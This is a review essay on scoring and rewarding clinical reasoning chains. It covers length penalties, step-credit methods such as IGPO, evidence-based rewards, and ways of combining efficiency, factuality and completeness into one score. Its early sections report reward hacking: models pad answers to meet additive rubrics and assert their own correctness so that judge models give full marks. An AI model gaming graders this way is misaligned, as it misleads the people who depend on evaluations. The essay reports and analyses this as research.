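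The lower rating for factual correctness doesn't necessarily mean that a larger share of the claims was false, because a judge who rates the whole response may react to the number of errors. Some of the added text was also nearly useless. For example, a standard line about consulting a doctor can satisfy a safety criterion without any reasoning about safety.

A model can also raise its score by stating that its answer is correct or meets the criteria. *OPD Before RL* (2026) found that judges could give such responses high scores. After 600 training steps, all eight responses to a prompt received full marks in 41.2% of cases. The rubric could no longer distinguish these responses, so any length penalty would have had more effect on their relative scores. The researchers regraded the responses with instructions to ignore mere claims of correctness.

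### When brevity becomes the reward

Asking a model for shorter reasoning can make it skip necessary steps. Min, Vaccarino and colleagues tested several prompts of this kind on Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking. Average accuracy on five benchmarks was 81.7% with full chains, 54.3% with a word limit for the whole chain, and 45.3% with a word limit for each step. The largest losses were on hard problems. On the 2025 AIME, accuracy fell from 83.3% to 20.0% with the whole-chain limit and to 10.0% with the per-step limit. PUMA saved about half as many tokens as the whole-chain limit did, but kept accuracy at 82.5%.

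Where the training examples stop also matters, because a short chain can reach a correct answer and still be a poor example to learn from. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model to imitate shortened chains that had led to correct answers. When they chose the stopping points at fixed intervals, average accuracy on three benchmarks fell from 63.0% to 54.1%, with 28% fewer tokens. When they used PUMA's stopping points, accuracy rose from 63.0% to 66.9%, with 19% fewer tokens. One benchmark has only 30 problems, so the gain is less certain than the loss.

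Other methods put length directly into the reward. Li, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Interventional Step Credit*, start with a reward for the whole response:

- Reward for a correct answer = 1 − 0.15 × S(z)
- Reward for a wrong answer = 0

Here z is how many standard deviations longer the response is than the average correct response to the same question, and S is a function that rises from 0 to 1. A correct answer of average length earns 0.925, and even a very long one earns about 0.85, so the model can't gain by giving a short wrong answer. But among correct answers the shortest always earns the most, and nothing in this reward discourages the model from cutting its explanation.

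IGPO adds credit for individual steps. To measure how much a step matters, the researchers change the model's parameters so that it becomes unlikely to write that step, then check how much its confidence in the answer changes. The 40% of steps with the largest changes count as important, and a second model learns to recognize them. When a correct response gets a higher reward than the others for the same question, its unimportant steps get only part of the reinforcement. When a correct response gets a lower reward because it is long, its important steps are exempt from the penalty.

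The table shows averages for six mathematics benchmarks. "Length penalty only" is an earlier method with the same kind of reward but no credit for steps.

| | Accuracy | Mean tokens |
|---|---|---|
| **1.5-billion-parameter model** | | |
| Before training | 54.5% | 7,754 |
| Length penalty only | 62.2% | 4,046 |
| IGPO | 62.9% | 3,319 |
| **7-billion-parameter model** | | |
| Before training | 69.4% | 6,557 |
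| Length penalty only | 73.7% | 4,233 |
| IGPO | 73.9% | 2,491 |

Nearly all of the gain in accuracy appears without step credit. Step credit seems mainly to shorten the output, with 18% fewer tokens for the smaller model and 41% fewer for the larger. ReasonEval, the step classifier, rated IGPO's chains less redundant than those of a rival method on all six benchmarks and more valid on most. That comparison doesn't show whether training made the reasoning better or worse.

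Step credit also depends on how much a step helps the model, so IGPO might give little credit to a step that rules out another diagnosis, even when a reader needs it. The training used only mathematics, so whether this would lower completeness in medicine is unknown.

### Rewards tied to evidence

A reward can also encourage short reasoning without measuring length. Jin and colleagues gave half of REFACT's reward for the correct answer, 30% for quoting enough evidence for another model to reach it, and the rest for accurate quotation and correct format. On five sets of questions about documents, the average answer score (F1) of a 4-billion-parameter model rose from 53.0 to 55.3, while its reasoning shrank from 969 to 401 tokens. On a harder benchmark, accuracy stayed at about 28% with less than a third of the tokens. But the model had first learned from compact reasoning chains written by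 Gemini, so the reward may not be what shortened its reasoning.

MedCEG uses a coverage reward but limits what there is to cover. Mu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *MedCEG*, had Gemini 2.5 Pro explain the answers to difficult medical questions. Other models converted each explanation into a graph of concepts and relations. The researchers then kept only the part that leads to the answer and removed shortcuts that skip a step. The reward for reasoning has three components:

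- Concepts: the average similarity between each reference concept and its closest match in the chain
- Relations: the share of reference relations that appear in the chain
- Connection: the share of reference relations that appear in the chain and form a single connected group

All three components measure recall, so they don't penalize irrelevant text. Even so, accuracy collapsed when the full graph was used instead of the reduced one. Mu and colleagues suggest that too many targets left the model little freedom to explore. Removing the connection component hurt performance more than removing either of the others, which suggests that listing the right concepts is not enough.

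Average accuracy across the six benchmarks, weighted equally, rose from 47.2% for the original model to 57.6% after it learned from examples, and to 60.7% after training with the reward. Most of the gain came before the reward was used. Three judge models gave MedCEG's reasoning an average score of 8.64, compared with 7.89 for the next-best model. The judges assessed logic, facts, evidence and clarity, but not length, so the reasoning could still be padded.

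In *MedAgent-R1*, Chen, Zhang and Cai (2026) trained a model that searches medical sources and then writes a summary with citations. The model gets credit for a correct answer only if the cited sources support every claim in the summary, and a single unsupported claim also brings a penalty. The table shows the effect of different rewards. "Coverage" is an F1 score for overlap with claims that physicians considered necessary, so extra claims can lower it.

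| | Accuracy | Unsupported claims | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 69.6% | 16.5% | 65.1 |
| Reward for correct answers only | 74.6% | 31.8% | 58.7 |
| Full reward without the all-claims condition | 75.0% | 12.8% | 74.2 |
| Full reward | 75.1% | 4.7% | 82.6 |

Rewarding a model only for correct answers raised accuracy by 5 points but nearly doubled the share of unsupported claims. Training with the full reward kept the accuracy gain and reversed the rise in unsupported claims. On a set of HealthBench conversations, the model trained with the full reward also scored 13.2 points higher for safety than the one rewarded only for correct answers.

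The all-claims condition does the opposite of an additive rubric by making every added claim a risk. This could lead the model to write one safe claim and stop, but the rise in coverage suggests that it didn't. The reward also has a "conciseness" term, which penalizes searches rather than words. Removing this term made little difference.

### Which remedies researchers have tested

Shortening responses is not enough to undo the effects of a reward that adds up scores for separate criteria. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained a version whose responses were 42% shorter, and judges found them no more appropriate than the longer ones. Changing the weights of the criteria left the appropriateness score at 25.3, compared with 54.1 before training. Training the model to imitate examples from the same data raised the score to 66.3, so the problem was adding up the criteria, not the data.

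Their remedy, ProRubric, combines separate criteria into larger requirements that a response must meet as a whole. Under the same 2,048-token limit, it beat the additive reward in 83% of decided blind comparisons in medicine and 79% in science. Giving the judge the full list of criteria and asking for one overall score worked almost as well in dialogue, but in science it recovered at most 3.2 points of appropriateness, compared with 7.5 for ProRubric.

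Giving credit only once for each distinct item removes the reward for repetition but not for guessing. *AffectGPT-RL* (2026) shows this in a simpler task, listing the emotions in a video. Synonyms earned no extra credit, but each new word was another chance to match the reference, so the model wrote long lists. The researchers had to multiply the reward by a penalty based on the number of words.

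*Rubric Dropout* (2026) removes a random part of the rubric at each training step so that a model can't rely on a fixed template. This may prevent some tricks, but it shouldn't remove the incentive to pad, because if every item is equally likely to be left out, mentioning one still raises the expected score and is never penalized.

The case for negative criteria, the obvious way to penalize unnecessary text, is weaker than it might seem. The rubric in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment included some, but responses met fewer of them as training went on. These criteria carried less than a tenth of the weight, so the result is little evidence about a rubric that gives them half.

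Separate judges for each score are also largely untested as a remedy. The REFACT and early-exit prompts both ask one judge for several scores, so an impression of wordiness could affect all of them. Chen and colleagues measured unsupported claims and coverage separately, which let them see that both got worse while accuracy improved, but they didn't compare this with a single judge that gives both scores. A direct test would add true but irrelevant sentences to the same reasoning chains and check whether the completeness score changes less when its judge isn't also scoring conciseness.

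## Combining the three scores or reporting them separately

In the invented Hashimoto case, the short chain is ahead on efficiency (87.5% to 70%) and factuality (100% to 85.7%), and the long chain is ahead on completeness (80% to 60%). Even if a perfect judge produced these scores, anyone who wants to call one chain better would have to decide how much weight to give completeness relative to efficiency and factuality. Every formula that combines the three scores into one sets that weight, usually implicitly.

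If one model beats another on all three scores, it ranks higher under any formula that rewards higher scores, so this is worth checking before arguing about weights. In MedR-Bench, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking beat QwQ on all three scores when the models had all the test results.

### Means

The plain mean gives the short chain 82.5% and the long chain 78.6%. Its main weakness is that two high scores can offset a very low one. The chain cut to a single sentence stating the diagnosis has a completeness of only 20%, yet its mean is 73.3%, about five points below the long chain's.

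Averaging the three scores with equal weights doesn't give them equal influence. In the oracle setting of MedR-Bench, efficiency varied by 26 points among the five models and completeness by 8, so a plain mean ranks those models largely by efficiency.

A weighted mean at least shows explicitly how much of one score offsets a loss in another. If efficiency and factuality have equal weights, the long chain scores higher when completeness has more than 44% of the total weight. Someone who thinks completeness matters as much as the other two scores together should therefore prefer the long chain.

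### F1 with a reference

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays closer to the lower of the two than an ordinary average does. With factuality in place of precision and completeness in place of recall:

- F1 = 2 × factuality × completeness / (factuality + completeness)

Under F1, the one-sentence chain scores 33.3%, the short chain 75.0% and the long chain 82.8%. The last two have switched order, partly because F1 penalizes the short chain's gaps more heavily and partly because it leaves out efficiency. If the short chain repeated itself ten times, its F1 would still be 75.0%.

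*VCR-Bench* (Qi, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) scores reasoning about videos with an F1 score, which combines recall and precision. The benchmark has 1,034 questions, with an average of 3.9 reference steps per question. GPT-4o splits a model's reasoning into steps and compares them with the reference steps. Recall is the share of reference steps that appear in the reasoning and are entirely correct. Precision is the number of correct steps divided by the number of correct and incorrect steps. OpenAI's o1 had the highest F1 of any model, 62.8%, with a recall of 56.9% and a precision of 70.1%.

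Precision in VCR-Bench leaves out any step that the judge can't confirm or refute from the reference. This avoids penalizing a model, at least on precision, for taking a sound route that the reference doesn't list, but it also leaves irrelevant text unpenalized. Anyone who cares about length would need to report efficiency alongside the F1.

### F1 with a target number of facts

Research on long factual texts often has no reference list, so it replaces recall with a target. *VERISCORE* (2024) describes the usual version, F1@K, which it adopts from SAFE. Let S be the number of supported claims in a response, and K the number of supported claims that would earn full recall. Then:

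- Precision = S / all claims in the response
- Recall at K = S / K, or 1 if S is larger than K
- F1@K = 2 × precision × recall at K / (precision + recall at K), or 0 if S is 0

The cap is useful because supported claims beyond K don't raise recall. But the score depends heavily on K. *FactReasoner* (2025) gives an example with a precision of 0.43 and an F1@K of 0.57 when K is 7, which fits a response with 6 supported claims out of 14. If K were 12, its F1@K would be 0.46.

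*VERISCORE* sets K to the median number of claims that the tested models wrote, so a response's score depends on which other models were tested. If each effective step in the Hashimoto chains counts as one claim, the short chain has 7 claims, all true, and the long one has 14, of which 12 are true. The median is 10.5, and the long chain scores 0.92 while the short one scores 0.80. If a third model that writes 5 claims is added, the median falls to 7, and the short chain's score rises to 1.00 while the long one's stays at 0.92.

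Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, call such targets "inherently brittle", since the right number of facts also depends on the question and how much detail the user wants. They instead extract a list of facts from retrieved documents and have a judge model rate each fact's relevance and salience from 1 to 5. They then give the important facts more weight when calculating recall. This method again requires a reference, which is difficult to choose.

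The target K is easier to defend when the task specifies which claims to include. *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (2025) studies texts that must include every claim in the input, and sets K to the number of those claims. Recall at K then comes close to measuring completeness. For clinical reasoning, K could be the number of reference steps, but a model could still reach K with true statements that aren't among those steps.

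### Lowest scores and minimum standards

Another option is to take the lowest of the three scores, so that a high score can't make up for a low one. That gives the short chain 60% and the long chain 70%. However, the rule assumes that 70% means the same thing on every score, which it doesn't. A good answer may normally miss 30% of the reference steps, but it would be alarming if 30% of its steps were false. In MedR-Bench's results for diagnosis and treatment, completeness was the lowest score in 14 of the 15 combinations of model and setting, so this rule would mostly rank models by completeness.

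A minimum standard handles the difference in scales better. For example, a hospital might require 90% factuality and then rank the remaining models by completeness. The long chain would fail, and the short one would rank first. With a minimum of 85%, both would pass and the long one would rank first. The all-claims condition in MedAgent-R1's training reward sets the minimum at 100%.

Any minimum has the weakness that a small difference in score near the threshold can decide whether a model passes. DeepSeek-R1's answer text has a factuality of 87.2% in the 1-turn setting, with an interval from 85.5% to 88.8%. It would pass a minimum of 87% and fail one of 88%, but the interval includes both thresholds, so the data can't show whether its true factuality is above or below either. I expect a minimum to work best for errors that are unacceptable at any rate, such as a dangerous dose, because nobody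 has to pick a percentage.

### The area of a polygon

In *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026) tested 21 models on 29 clinical cases and combined each model's accuracy in five areas into one score, PrIME-LLM. The areas were differential diagnosis (listing the possible diseases), diagnostic testing, final diagnosis, management and miscellaneous questions. To calculate the score, the researchers plotted the five results on a radar chart and divided the area of the resulting polygon by the area for a perfect model. One of them told Medical Economics that they did this because a plain average can make a model look better than it is when it is very weak in one important area.

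The polygon consists of five triangles, each between two neighboring axes, so the formula is:

- PrIME-LLM = (x₁x₂ + x₂x₃ + x₃x₄ + x₄x₅ + x₅x₁) / 5

The area calculation multiplies only neighboring scores, so the result can change with the order of the axes. A model that scores 100% on two axes and 50% on the other three gets 0.50 if its two strong axes are neighbors and 0.45 if they aren't. A balanced model with the same average, 70% on every axis, gets 0.49. Rao and colleagues intend the area to reward balanced competence, but in this example the order of the axes determines whether the balanced model scores higher than the uneven one.

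When a radar chart has three axes, their order doesn't affect the area, because each axis is next to both of the others. For efficiency, factuality and completeness, the short chain scores 66.7% by area and the long chain scores 61.5%.

Rao and colleagues also point out that PrIME-LLM separates the models more widely than accuracy does, with scores of 0.64 to 0.78 against accuracies of 0.81 to 0.90. Most of the extra spread comes from squaring, because the polygon area for a balanced model is the square of its accuracy. Squaring 0.81 and 0.90 gives 0.66 and 0.81, a gap about as wide as the one they found. The two measures ranked the models in almost the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.98.

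### The formula decides the winner

The same kind of reversal as in the invented example of the short and long chains occurs in the average scores that Qiu and colleagues published for the 1-turn setting. The combined figures below are calculations from those averages, not results that the benchmark reports.

| Formula | Short chain | Long chain | DeepSeek-R1, answer text | QwQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
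| Plain mean | **82.5** | 78.6 | **79.3** | 77.4 |
| Mean with half the weight on completeness | 76.9 | **78.9** | 73.2 | **74.7** |
| F1 of factuality and completeness | 75.0 | **82.8** | 67.3 | **76.1** |
| Lowest score | 60.0 | **70.0** | 54.9 | **66.9** |
| Completeness, if factuality is at least 90% | **60.0** | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Area of the triangle | **66.7** | 61.5 | **61.3** | 59.5 |

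DeepSeek-R1 leads on the plain mean because its efficiency is 19 points higher. F1 ignores efficiency, so QwQ's 12-point lead in completeness puts it ahead. In treatment planning, DeepSeek-R1 leads by only 0.4 points on the mean (86.0 against 85.6), while QwQ leads by 6 points on F1. With all the test results, DeepSeek-R1 leads under both formulas. So the choice of formula changes which model ranks higher in two of the three settings, at least for this pair.

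An F1 calculated from average precision and recall is somewhat too high. The proper method is to calculate F1 for each case and then average, which can never give a larger number. In Jafari and colleagues' results on one set of questions, GPT-4o-mini's average precision of 38.6% and average recall of 42.6% would combine to 40.5%, but its average F1 was 36.8%. A similar correction to both models' scores wouldn't remove QwQ's lead of nearly 9 points over DeepSeek-R1. The correction would have to be much larger for QwQ. A more serious reason to treat the lead with caution is that QwQ's completeness average seems to leave out some cases.

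### The case for one number

A hospital that can license only one model has to rank the candidates. If the evaluators don't combine the scores, the hospital will do it informally, perhaps by looking at whichever score comes first in the table. An explicit formula is easier to criticize than an informal judgment. Reinforcement learning also usually needs a single reward for each response.

I find this a convincing reason to calculate a single number, but not to publish only that number. Readers need the three scores to apply their own weights, and they can't recover those scores from a mean of 79.

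A combined score can lose the information a user most needs. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026), a paper by the data-curation company DatologyAI, compares a verbose reasoning model with a concise one on two tests of image captions. At about 2 billion parameters, the verbose model scored 13.1 points higher on mentioning the objects it should and 10.2 points lower on the precision of its claims. The average difference is less than 2 points, so a combined score would make the two models' captions look similar.

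In a milder example from VCR-Bench, o1 leads GPT-4o by 8 points overall, but by 4 points on steps that describe the video and 15 points on steps that draw conclusions from it. A developer trying to improve GPT-4o would want to see these separate scores.

Even PrIME-LLM, which was meant to expose weak areas, should be reported with the separate results. Often, more than 80% of a model's answers to the differential diagnosis questions were not fully correct, which a reader couldn't tell from a combined score of 0.64 or 0.78.

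### Scores as curves

Another objection to fixed scores, combined or not, is that they describe a model at only one token limit. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests AI models, argues in *More compute, more capability* (2026) that evaluators should report a curve showing how performance changes as a model gets more tokens. On AISI's cybersecurity tasks, raising one recent model's limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the length of task it could reliably complete from about 40 minutes of human work to about 4 hours.

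Plotting reasoning scores against the number of tokens would help to distinguish a model that reasons better from one that just writes more. QwQ's lead over DeepSeek-R1 in completeness in the 1-turn setting might shrink or disappear if the two were compared at the same number of tokens. The curves could also cross, in which case the more complete model would depend on the token budget.

Curves cost more to produce and aren't always worth the expense. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, suggests that a single score is fine when extra spending barely changes it. AISI found that every model's score on HealthBench stopped rising within its usual budget, and suggests that more compute helps most where a model can check its own work, for instance by running code. Medical answers may therefore need curves less than programming does. But HealthBench measures the quality of a response,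 and the completeness of a chain of thought could keep rising after response quality levels off.

How researchers limit tokens also matters. A model told beforehand that it has 1,000 tokens might plan differently from one whose long chain is cut off after 1,000. METR notes that the two methods are comparable only if the model's behavior doesn't depend on what it expects to happen later.

METR also describes three ways to get a single number from a curve: fix the spending and compare scores, fix the score and compare spending, or write down a utility function that states how much spending a given improvement is worth. The last makes the trade-off most explicit. For example, the long chain gains 20 points of completeness for 12 extra steps, or about 1.7 points per step. If only completeness and length matter, the long chain is better when avoiding an extra step is worth less than that, and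 worse otherwise.

### Different weights for different uses

How much of a burden a step is depends on who has to read it. The weights below are my guesses for four uses, and nobody seems to have tested anything like them. Each set lists efficiency, factuality and completeness, in that order.

| Use | Text to score | Weights | Short chain | Long chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician with two minutes | Answer text | 30/50/20 | **88.3** | 79.9 |
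| Student | Answer text | 10/40/50 | 78.8 | **81.3** |
| Auditor | Thinking text, if available | 0/50/50 | 80.0 | **82.9** |
| Automated pipeline | None | Accuracy and cost only | Cheaper | Dearer |

**The clinician** has a time limit, which a weight represents poorly. If each step takes ten seconds to read and check, two minutes is enough for 12 steps. The clinician can finish the short chain but would leave eight steps of the long one unread. A better measure would be how much of the reference the first 12 steps cover. This applies METR's method of fixing spending to a reader's time. A good long chain that puts the decisive findings first could then score higher than a short one.

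Clinical use also needs a minimum standard for critical steps, because no weighted mean would show that both chains omit the step about the pituitary.

**The student** loses little from a restatement and may learn from it, so efficiency gets a low weight. Completeness matters most because a student can't fill in missing steps. I'm less comfortable with the result here because the long chain wins despite falsely claiming that healthy people never have antibodies against the thyroid, and a student is the reader least likely to notice the error. Unless a teacher checks the text, I would add a strict minimum for factuality, which would make the short chain win.

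**The auditor** is looking for errors and has time to read everything, so a list of the false steps is more useful than a percentage, which extra true steps can raise. The weights in the table are useful only for deciding which model to audit first. An auditor who wants to know what led to the answer also needs a test of faithfulness, which none of the three scores provides.

No one reads the pipeline's answers, so the obvious measure is cost per correct answer, which is the cost of an answer divided by the accuracy. The DatologyAI paper uses this measure to compare the company's own 4-billion-parameter model with Qwen3.5-4B on 20 sets of questions about images. DatologyAI's model had an accuracy of 69.1% and an estimated cost of $1.34 per million correct answers, compared with 70.4% and $47.24 for Qwen3.5-4B.

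Dividing by accuracy fixes an exchange rate between cost and accuracy that, according to the paper, may not suit every application, so the factor of 35 may not settle which model to use. Qwen's answers cost about $32 more per million, and about 13,000 more of them are correct, so each additional correct answer costs about a quarter of a cent. Someone labeling holiday photos may not care about that 1.3% of answers, but if a wrong answer costs even a dollar, Qwen is the better buy, assuming the small difference in accuracy is real.

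Money is also a better unit than tokens for a pipeline. The same paper cites Noam Brown of OpenAI, who favors plotting performance against compute but notes that models split text into tokens differently and have different prices per token.

### What a usable report contains

A report of reasoning scores should let readers apply their own weights and see what the comparison depends on. For the two models that switch places in the 1-turn setting, it would look roughly like this, with 95% intervals in parentheses:

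| | DeepSeek-R1 | QwQ |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | 95.9% (95.0–96.7) | 77.0% (75.3–78.6) |
| Factuality | 87.2% (85.5–88.8) | 88.1% (86.5–89.8) |
| Completeness | 54.9% (52.8–57.0) | 66.9% (63.8–70.0) |
| Accuracy | 71.8% (68.9–74.6) | 63.7% (60.7–66.8) |
| Mean tokens per case | Not in the results tables | Not in the results tables |
| Text scored | Answer text | Search and explanation together |
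| Judge model | GPT-4o | GPT-4o |
| Source of the reference | Discussion sections of case reports, summarized by GPT-4o | Same |

QwQ covers more of the reference reasoning and leads on F1, but its diagnostic accuracy is 8 points lower, so a reader who saw only F1 might well pick the wrong model.

If the report includes a combined score, that score needs its own confidence interval. This can't be calculated from the intervals for the three parts alone, because it also depends on whether cases with low completeness tend to have low efficiency or factuality. DeepSeek-R1's 2-point lead on the plain mean could be within the range of chance or just outside it, depending on those correlations. The report should also include the number of cases behind each average, given the doubts about QwQ's.

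The row stating which text was scored may matter most for this pair of models. If the judge reads DeepSeek-R1's thinking text instead of its answer text, its F1 rises from 67.3% to 75.7%, almost level with QwQ's 76.1%, and its mean rises to 80.6%. Most of QwQ's advantage on F1 therefore comes from comparing QwQ's full search with DeepSeek-R1's summary. Token counts for both texts would show how many more tokens the extra completeness requires.

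Readers need to know the judge's exact version and prompt, since a stricter definition of a "related" step could lower every completeness score. They also need to know who wrote the reference, whether a model rewrote it, and whether it marks any steps as critical. Without that last detail, they can't tell whether the 45% of reference steps missing from DeepSeek-R1's answers are mostly background or include the findings that should have determined the diagnosis.
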